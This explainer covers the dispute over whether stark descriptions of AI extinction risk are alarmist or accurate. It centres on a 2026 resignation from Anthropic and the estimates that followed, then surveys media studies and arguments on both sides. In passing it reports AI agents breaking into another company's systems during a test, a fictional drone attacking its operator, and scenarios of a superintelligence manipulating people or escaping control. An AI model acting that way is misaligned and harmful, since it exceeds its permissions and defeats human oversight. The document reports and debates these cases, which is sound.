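# Lurid or accurate? The dispute over graphic descriptions of AI risk

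## What is the dispute about?

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the outcomes they fear in stark terms, including the death of every human being. Critics call such language lurid or alarmist and say that it frightens people without informing them. Defenders answer that the danger is that bad and that milder words hide it. Most of the argument concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but people also argue about how to describe harms that AI already causes. Specialists have had this dispute for years, and it reached a mass audience in September 2026.

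### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years, first at its rival OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he explained his resignation in a thread on X, writing that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and gave a date, "by the end of the decade". He added that this was no marketing stunt, and that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting in private that they are afraid. The thread was therefore part of the dispute over language, because it accused his former colleagues of understatement.

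Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied within a day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He also estimated the probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In a follow-up post, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduced, he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying "Right now there's no risk of extinction," according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher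 Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

The next evening the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, about Hubinger's figure. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as saying, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, though he thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. When he confirmed the 10% figure, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, said "Wow... oh my God" and asked how it would happen. According to the transcript in The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026), Hinton at first declined to speculate because there were so many ways. When she asked for a single example, he mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos that an AI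 could cause just by talking to people.

By 10 September Coxon's post had over 150 million views (Fortune, 2026), and commentators had reached opposite conclusions about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many took Hubinger's reply for a communications blunder or for "fear marketing". Anthropic was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The Daily Wire called the affair "AI hysteria". The computer scientist Cal Newport found the rhetoric "deranged", but in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he also wanted Congress to consider acting against the companies, because he read the posts as a confession of recklessness. The commentator Andrew Doyle, by contrast, stressed that many of the warnings come from people who have built these systems. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers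 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The editors at Axios called the warnings vague and impossible to appraise, but also thought it reckless not to take them seriously.

The marketing charge is weak against Coxon. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six before their stock vests, so he left with no shares to promote. That argument doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed, and even a sincere warning can be wrong.

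### Severity, detail and probability

Much of the reaction failed to distinguish between a warning's severity, detail and stated probability, which can vary separately. Severity is how bad the described outcome is. Detail is how much the speaker says about how it would happen and what it would be like. Stated probability is how likely the speaker says it is. A description with many concrete details is vivid, whether or not it is true. Calling it "lurid" adds the judgment that it shocks more than it informs.

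The table sorts the September warnings by these properties. Its last row is a news explainer from the same week, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Warning | Severity | Detail | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | Everyone dies | No account of how | "Could", by the end of the decade |
| Hubinger's reply | Everyone dies | None | More than 10% within ten years |
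| Hinton on Newsnight | Everyone dies | A few means, on request | About 10%, with the caveat that nobody can estimate it |
| Axios explainer | Everyone dies | Two broad paths: people misusing AI as a weapon, people losing control of it | "Non-zero" |

None of these is graphic, and none describes a death. People were stunned by the severity of the claim, together with a number and a date, so anyone who calls the September posts lurid is objecting to the claim rather than to gore. The word "could" in Coxon's sentence is also less informative than it seems, because the sentence would be true whether the builders put the chance at one in a thousand or nine in ten.

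An invented case shows how far the properties come apart. Suppose that a dam above a town has a true 10% chance of failing within ten years. Someone could tell the residents so in any of these ways:

- As a statistic: "Ten-year probability of failure: 0.10."
- As a plain sentence: "There is one chance in ten that the dam breaks within ten years and drowns the town."
- As a scene: "One time in ten, something like this happens before 2036. The wall goes at night. Water reaches Mill Street in four minutes and climbs the stairs faster than a child can, and rescuers spend the week cutting bodies out of attics. Nine times in ten, the dam holds."

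The probability is the same each time. The scene is both graphic and calibrated. (Beliefs are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often such things turn out true, so about a tenth of the things a person calls 10% likely should happen.) A leaflet telling residents that the dam meets current standards and gives no cause for concern is calm but badly wrong. Whether a description is graphic or calm is poor evidence of whether it is accurate. Cutting the last sentence from the scene would make it much more misleading without making it more graphic.

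### Two ways to go wrong

Critics of stark language mostly worry that a warning can leave its audience with too high an estimate of the danger. A warning is "alarmist" if it claims more danger, or more certainty of danger, than the evidence supports.

A description of AI risk can also leave the audience with too low an estimate, or with the right number and no grasp of what the outcome means. Someone may repeat "10%" correctly but treat it like a 10% chance of rain. Hinton tries to prevent this by comparing the risk to a car accident. In 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his Guardian interview, he remarks that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

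Axios made a similar comparison with aircraft, imagining Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. But it also noted that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If a speaker means "I can't rule it out and have no good way to put a number on it", people who hear something like a measured failure rate are taking the figure as more precise than it is. Alarmed listeners have understood correctly, however, if the 10% is a probability the speaker would bet on.

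Hinton himself leans towards the looser reading. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied, as 凤凰网 reports, that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. A number used that way is more a rough description than a measurement. That is a fair use of language, but listeners can't tell from the number alone that it is meant that way.

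Some critics think the argument should not be about numbers at all. Prospect objects mainly to framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress and in what words. On this view, people who debate whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 1% have already accepted that extinction is the thing to discuss and that the industry's own staff are the people to ask. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate could be presented within a framing that Prospect rejects.

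### What anyone can check

The dam was easy because the example stipulated the true risk. With AI there is no such figure. People in the field trade estimates under the name p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and the estimates don't even describe the same event:

- In May 2023 Christiano gave 10 to 20% for an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, as Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported.
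- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", by the account in Axios.
- Hinton's 10 to 20% was, in an earlier interview that Fortune covered, a figure for AI taking control, and he called it a "wild guess". All he claimed experts could agree on was that the chance lay between 1% and 99%. In the October 2026 interview the same range had become the chance of extinction within a few decades.

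Other people reject the premise. Newport, for example, doesn't believe that agents built on today's language models can by themselves become superintelligent. Waiting won't show whose estimates of the risk were calibrated, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check them. So a critic who calls a warning alarmist, or a defender who calls a calm statement a whitewash, has usually made an assumption about how great the risk is, which is the point they disagree on.

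Readers can still check a lot without knowing the true probability of extinction, including whether a report states a claim accurately and whose estimate it is. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) wrongly combined two people's claims. Hubinger gave the 10% figure for the ten years to 2036, while Coxon gave the end of the decade as a date, without a percentage. The headline therefore presented a ten-year risk as a risk over about four years. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that Hubinger gave a personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

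Read literally, Coxon's most quoted sentence is a claim about what AI builders believe. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, both vouched for it, and a survey could test how far it holds across the industry. A sceptic can accept that the builders believe this and still think they are deluded.

The incidents cited in a warning can also be checked. Coxon cited the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked outside systems, in his words "entirely of their own accord". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* recounts that OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The event is not in doubt, but Newport attributes the summer's attacks to agents that people had equipped with hacking tools, stripped of guardrails and left running for long stretches without supervision.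 Coxon's phrase omits these details, and a listener who knows them may well picture the event differently.

Perhaps the most useful check is to compare what the audience comes to believe with what the speaker believes. Hubinger thinks that present models pose little risk but that the risk over the next ten years is high. If people finish reading his post afraid that this year's chatbot will kill them, then by his own standard they have been misled, whoever turns out to be right about superintelligence. Experiments and surveys can measure this gap between the audience's beliefs and the speaker's.

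### From *Superintelligence* to Coxon

The claims weren't new, as Prospect pointed out with some irritation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. When a CBS interviewer asked Hinton in March 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed, said the chance was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and settled on "not inconceivable". News articles then quoted the phrase with so little of the exchange that the post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* reproduced the full passage.

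In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement named the most severe outcome possible but gave no details or probability, which is probably part of why so many people who otherwise disagreed could sign it. The journal Nature responded within weeks with an editorial against doomsday talk.

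Then the subject faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) describes a public that had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and had stopped talking about the end of the world. One exception was Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2025. The book includes a fictional story of how humanity ends. Its title's claim of near-certain death is conditional, but the "if" is easy to lose in retelling. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a far weaker claim about probability, speaking only of a "non-zero chance" that AI could kill everyone on the planet (NDTV, *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*).

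So the warnings hardly became more severe between 2023 and 2026, and Christiano had given a number as early as May 2023. The short timelines and the open agreement of current staff were newer in September. The audience had also changed. A second article in Fortune (2026) notes that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and that by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Part of the response to Coxon may therefore have had little to do with his choice of words.

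### Graphic accounts of present harm

Stark descriptions cover AI's immediate harms as well as extinction. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or could soon cause, such as bias, fraud, job loss or damage to vulnerable users. Some accounts of them are far more graphic than anything Coxon or Hubinger wrote. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and their complaint quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length.

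This case involves one death, which has already happened and is described in great detail. It is uncertain how far the chatbot contributed, which OpenAI contests, and how often anything similar happens among hundreds of millions of users. A single case can't answer the second question. Although no superintelligence is involved, readers can make the same two errors as before. They may come away thinking that such deaths are common, or hear that these deaths are rare and never take in what one of them involves.

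Critics of extinction talk often want more attention for these nearer harms, and they don't always ask for gentler words. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, quoted in Salon, thinks the "machine-god narrative" is meant to distract the public from what is "really existential". Her first example is AI in "killing machines" already used in war.

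## Why do critics say that graphic warnings mislead?

Gebru's complaint is about attention. Other critics say that the warnings advertise the companies' products, that the evidence is too weak for such language, that the language comes from religion and science fiction, or that it will get somebody killed. The complaints are independent, some of them conflict, and one comes from a man who thinks the danger is real.

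### Crowding out immediate harms

In June 2023, Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors gave two reasons, which the AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies the social consequences of AI, has reprinted. The first is that presenting AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings AI companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that it lets executives and technologists, a rather uniform group, run the discussion of risk and leaves other people out. The editors closed by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Price and Connelly (2023) quote this line in *Nature and the Machines* and argue that Nature ignored the consequences of being wrong.

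Neither reason bears on whether AI could kill everyone. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, makes this complaint, saying that the editors had dismissed the danger "without engagement". The editors could answer that they were writing about public debate, and that a way of talking can do harm even if the claims are true.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe how the crowding out might work in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so much, and money spent on one problem isn't available for another. They add that the two sets of worries can call for opposite laws. A government that fears an AI beyond human control might stop developers from releasing their models openly. But open release helps outsiders see how models work and makes it harder for a few firms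 to own the technology, so the rule would set back people who care about transparency and monopoly. This is a better argument than the one about attention, because extra attention wouldn't remove the conflict.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker is more concerned with who is speaking. She says in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the tech industry never need to worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job, a loan or parole. She and her co-authors think that talk of calamity also hides AI's benefits, such as helping radiologists pick out high-risk patients.

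Lennard (2026) took up the complaint in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept in September. She found it suspicious that Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe, but she thinks that, whatever their motives, extinction is a very convenient subject for companies that would rather not discuss the harms people already know about.

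In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, two doctoral researchers, Brauner and Chan, reply that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues partly agree. They would keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons and fund research on detecting manipulative systems, and people on either side could support both. Their claim that attention to extinction crowds out attention to current harms, but not the reverse, is harder to defend. If attention is finite, a parliament that spends its session on deepfakes has less left for superintelligence. Experiments on individual readers have also found little sign so far that extinction warnings reduce concern about nearer harms, although legislatures may well behave differently.

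### How much of the coverage is about doom?

The Nature editors described doomsday talk as "dominating debates about AI". Researchers who have counted news articles find much less of it than the editors implied.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the most direct count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise every negative effect of AI each article described. Of the 42,853 articles whose text they could obtain, 16,312 described at least one negative effect. GPT-4o then sorted the effects into categories, and a single article could fall into several.

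| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, distorted body image |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material |
| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control over AI |
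| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, damage from mining |

Existential harms appeared in about one in fourteen of the articles that mentioned any harm. That is roughly 1,180 articles, or under 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

The figure is rough. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on about a thousand examples, the model scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many relevant cases it found with how many of its picks were right. They then kept only six categories, and in each the model had found at least 70% of the relevant cases. The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls. Still, 7% is so far from dominance that only an enormous error would change the conclusion. But in the table, existential risks appear in almost four times as many articles as environmental ones, so critics who think AI's energy and water use deserved more coverage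 in those years have a case.

How often readers see warnings of existential risk probably depends on which outlets they read. In the 27-country sample, 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered existential risks, against 6.8% from left-leaning ones. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked more closely at American outlets and found that about 20% of their articles on AI's harms dealt with the safety, failures and limits of AI systems. Among these, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could cause mass harm or extinction.

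Even so, news coverage used language of danger more often after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, studied 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites, covering the six months before the launch and the six months after. The share of articles containing such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators also read 400 sentences that contained it. AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones by one annotator's count, and in 31% and 67.5% by the other's.

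Much of that increase came from particular abuses such as fraud. But sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to nearly 30% of the later sample. People who read those sentences learn that AI is dangerous without learning how. This is close to what many critics object to, and more detail would help with it.

Other counts are consistent with this. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that most articles about AI in a Swedish sample made no core argument about risk, and that articles on short-term risks increased more than articles on long-term ones. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) extracted topics from about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. Existential risk is one of dozens of topics they list, along with bias, job replacement, misinformation and robot vacuum cleaners, though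 the list doesn't show how much space each topic takes up.

All of this material dates from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show how much of the news in September 2026 was about extinction. Article counts also don't measure prominence. The Nature editors may have been thinking more of governments than of newspapers, and Price and Connelly noted in 2023 that the question had reached the White House and Downing Street. A subject that made up 7% of the coverage could have taken up a much larger share of ministers' time.

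### Warnings as advertising

Coxon insisted that his post was no marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilization. He jokes that an AI capable of that can handle a few work emails. He thinks the pitch works whether or not anyone intends it. Coxon left with no shares to promote, which clears him of one motive but doesn't answer Serazio's argument.

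Critics writing in Scientific American went further and accused corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports and "fearmongering terminology" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert on AI. Enthusiasts and doomsayers from the industry both tell audiences how awesome the technology is, and on this view journalists believe them too readily and give outside critics little room.

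Other critics think the warnings are aimed at lawmakers rather than customers. In 2023 Altman suggested that the US government license the developers it trusted to train AI. Emad Mostaque, then head of the smaller company Stability AI, called such licences "a kinda moat", according to The Conversation, because they would protect the market leaders from small competitors.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear-mongering to capture regulators. He was responding on X to an essay in which Jack Clark argued that optimism about AI should go together with "appropriate fear", since its makers don't fully understand what they are building. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that the Californian law his company had backed exempts smaller firms.

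These charges partly conflict. Nature's editors thought that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation, while Sacks thought it was producing too much regulation. They could both be partly right if the companies want light rules aimed at far-off dangers. To show that, a critic has to establish which rules the companies asked for and whom those rules would burden. The tone of the companies' warnings isn't evidence either way.

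Marketing can't be the only reason for the warnings, because many come from people who have no AI to sell. Bostrom's book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so it can't have been written to promote their products. Stephen Hawking issued similar warnings, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Soares and Yudkowsky work at a non-profit institute and want the whole industry to stop. They do have a book to sell, and safety organisations need donors, so perfectly disinterested people are rare. Lennard adds that the people who profit from AI are likely to be the same people who would profit from investment in making it safe.

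The warnings don't look like a very good advertising campaign, either. Serazio himself describes AI as deeply unpopular, and the themes of the more than seventy AI television commercials he studied included efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September scare. Advertising should raise stock prices, though a few days of falling prices prove little.

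Some of the people offering reassurance also have a stake in the industry. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's figure as unscientific, sells AI chips. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay with three others, is a vice president at Google. Disqualifying everyone with a stake in the industry would also remove a good part of the case for calm.

### Too little evidence for such strong words

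Richards and colleagues, responding to the extinction statement of May 2023, call extinction by AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They base this on how species have died out in the past, when superior intelligence wasn't the deciding factor. When plants diversified in the Late Devonian, they changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. When one species does wipe out another, it competes for the same resources, hunts or over-consumes it, or ruins its climate or habitat.

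Critics argue that today's AI does none of these things. AI depends on people for energy, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could run everything from the mines to the chip factories. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software. AI can't hunt anyone unless somebody gives it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its carbon emissions were tiny next to those of construction and transport, and people decide whether to build more data centres. Each of these steps would give people a chance to see the danger becoming real and intervene.

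They then consider the reply that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance of it deserves priority. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Suppose that the importance of a risk is its probability *p* multiplied by how bad the outcome would be. If extinction is infinitely bad, then *p* × ∞ = ∞ for every *p* above zero, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of it matters as much as a one-in-ten chance, and more than any ordinary problem. Nobody sets priorities this way. Governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, even though a large one could end the human species.

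That is a good argument against anyone who admits that *p* is tiny. It doesn't apply to Hubinger, who puts *p* above 10%. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying means 800 million expected deaths. That number is finite, so concern about it doesn't depend on Pascal's infinities. The disagreement is about the probability.

The checkpoints can also be questioned, because they concern mines, factories and weapons, whereas Hubinger's worry was recursive self-improvement, which would happen earlier and mostly inside computers. A superintelligence might also persuade people to build the factories for it. Richards and colleagues recommend dealing with manipulation as companies deal with phishing, by training people and writing protective software. The two sides disagree about whether that would work against something far cleverer than the people it was deceiving.

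The essay in Prospect criticizes the concepts more than the biology. Artificial general intelligence, the supposed last stage before superintelligence, usually means the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person, but empathy and emotional intelligence don't count. According to the essay, the term covers whatever human abilities the industry might be able to build and sell, and is arbitrary as a description of the human mind. Forecasts in the field also have a poor record. Some researchers in the 1950s expected machines with human-like thought within a couple of decades, but a computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997. Still, a computer did eventually win, and a machine wouldn't need empathy to be dangerous.

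Some critics infer from people's behaviour that they don't believe their own warnings. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked whether the signatories of the extinction statement thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they wrote, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair test for people who could end the danger by stopping. But an executive who believes that competitors would carry on can keep going without contradicting himself, although that belief is convenient for him. The behaviour has also changed since 2023, with Coxon resigning and the heads of three AI companies asking for a slowdown.

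If the evidence is thin, that weakens the critics' claims as well as the warnings. Richards and colleagues put no number on "extremely unlikely", and if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, nobody knows that it is small. The objection is strongest against warnings that sound certain, because the claim that AI will kill everyone needs a much better argument than the claim that it could.

### Religion and science fiction

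When Hinton began to speak publicly about the danger of AI in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". Critics worry that people will be persuaded by a familiar story rather than by evidence. Prospect traces that story from *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity, to *The Terminator*. According to CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a long run of films after 1945 taught audiences that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk, and nuclear war became the template for later fears about technology.

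At least one graphic warning has clearly misled people. In 2023 several news outlets reported that a military drone had attacked its own operator because the operator stood between it and its objective. It later turned out that this had been a simulation, and then that the simulation had never taken place. *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'* (Olson, 2023) recounts that a US Air Force colonel had described a thought experiment at a conference as if it were real. The story was vivid and easy to believe, and it reached far more people than an equally false but dull version would have.

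A claim can resemble fiction and still be true. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before any were built. But such a resemblance is a reason to check where a claim came from, and a single phone call might have been enough to check the drone story.

The religious comparison is partly about the story's structure. Lennard hears "theological overtones" in a story where humanity approaches a threshold and finds either total destruction or salvation beyond it. People who don't want to slow AI down also use religious language. The investor Peter Thiel lectured in San Francisco in 2025 about a coming Antichrist who opposes technology, as Abrams (2026) mentions in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*.

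Amodei makes this complaint too, although he accepts that the danger is real. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he warned against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. His impression was that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was bound to follow. He wanted discussion of the risks to be "sober, fact-based, and well equipped to survive changing tides", a phrase that Abrams quotes.

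Amodei objects to the way people talk about the danger because of what he thinks it does to the audience, but he doesn't ask anyone to describe a smaller danger. His evidence for this effect is mainly his own impression. AI policy might have become partisan whatever words people had used.

His advice also has the drawback that Coxon complained about. An outsider who hears an executive speak soberly about AI can't easily tell whether the executive is being careful or playing down the danger. A speaker can reduce that problem by stating the severity and probability plainly and being sober about everything else.

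### Violence and despair

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. According to *On AI Doom*, a blog post newellstreet published the following month, the bottle got no further than a driveway gate. Before the attack the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had told reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably lead to human extinction. Abrams writes that he had a manifesto with a list of AI executives to kill and an account of how AI would destroy humanity. newellstreet says he had also published a post on the subject a couple of months earlier. Abrams and newellstreet are commentators, and their details about his writings and motives are best treated as allegations.

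Abrams thinks that apocalyptic talk makes such attacks more likely, because people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and may decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She points to the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to justify its brutality and mobilise followers, and to the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. The Zizians' leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the Rationalist community, an online movement in which worry about AI is common, and gradually came to favour violence to stop AI. Abrams adds that LaSota doesn't represent that community.

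The attack on Altman's home shows that fear of extinction can be part of a violent person's stated reasons, but not how much the wording of anyone's warning contributed. Nobody knows whether the suspect would have stayed at home if he had read only plain statements of the same probability, or whether he would have found another cause. As newellstreet observes, his beliefs about the danger weren't far from those of leading figures in the field. Altman himself said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Many people hold such beliefs peacefully, so something else must set the suspect apart, and one case isn't enough to identify it.

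Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed that they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and hardly any of them attack anyone because of that belief. To learn whether AI warnings raise the rate of violence, researchers would have to compare people who had heard them with similar people who had not, and attacks are too rare for that to work. Still, if a post spreads as widely as Coxon's did, even a minute effect on each reader could produce another attack, and the writer has no way to rule that out.

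Another problem with asking for milder words is that they would reduce the danger only if they also changed what people believe. Someone who thinks that a few executives are about to kill his family has the same motive whether he got the idea from a table of probabilities or from a horror story. Changing his belief would be good if it were false, but a kind of concealment if it were true. Abrams wants AI leaders to be transparent about risks while avoiding "doomerism" and relying on facts, not fear, but she doesn't say what they should do when they think the facts are frightening.

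People who warn of extinction can argue on practical grounds that violence wouldn't work. A company can replace an executive within days, its competitors would carry on in the meantime, and the people calling for laws would lose support. A warning that includes this argument gives a frightened reader less reason to act alone than one that only gives a date and names who is to blame.

Despair is less visible in the public record than an attack. Abrams opens with the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, in which someone says they know people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. A parent who believes that might campaign harder or give up on the future altogether. The remark is hard to bear because those parents sound so certain, though it contains no graphic detail.

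## Why do others say that restrained language understates the danger?

Coxon accused senior people at AI companies of softening their words in public. Nate Soares had made a similar complaint fifteen months earlier about his own allies, who work on AI policy because they fear extinction but talk to politicians about something else. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, calls this cowardice and thinks it makes the danger look smaller than these allies believe it is.

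### Naming the problem you believe in

Soares argues that listeners take cues from a speaker's embarrassment. If someone mentions extinction apologetically, as if only a crank would worry about it, the audience is likely to conclude that only cranks do. A speaker who raises it as a serious and widely shared concern is more likely to get a serious reply. This is plausible, since most listeners can't judge the technical arguments and have to rely partly on the speaker's manner.

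A badly chosen example can also make the danger look small. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim anyone made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official answered that his own worries were much bigger. He feared superintelligence would wipe people "completely off the map", and thought this could start in as little as three years.

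Soares makes the same point about policy requests. A Californian bill that some of his friends helped to draft mostly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He thinks listeners notice a mismatch when someone who expects everyone to die asks for annual reports. They may decide that the speaker doesn't believe the claim or has another motive. But a small request can also be honest. An engineer who is sure that a dam will fail might still start by asking for an inspection, because that is what the council will grant this year.

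He concludes that people should name the problem they actually believe in. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky, adds two reasons that don't depend on how listeners judge a speaker. Rules against deepfakes wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and there may be too little time to lead politicians gradually from familiar problems to this one.

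Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. He suggests politely telling a senator that the senator needn't agree, saying what one believes, offering to go through the reasons, and cooperating in the meantime wherever interests overlap. He accepts that arrogance annoys people and can cause a backlash. One of his model sentences is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He disapproves of speakers who think the danger is substantial but say that it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. He judges speakers by whether they have plainly named the key issue, and says the aim isn't to cause as much concern as possible.

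So he is asking people to be honest about severity and probability. He hardly mentions detail, and none of his model sentences describes how anybody dies. A critic who dislikes graphic warnings could accept his whole argument, which also applies to people who are less worried than he is. One commenter on the post, who rejects the claim in the title of Soares's book, recommended that people identify what they do believe with confidence and say it without shame, for example that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

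### Blurbs and dinners

Soares's main evidence is the response to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he says doesn't mince words. He reports whom he and Yudkowsky approached for endorsements and what happened:

| People approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise, one had no time |
| People reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Most endorsed the book |
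| Famous strangers, emailed cold | Few replied |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined, though some praised it privately |

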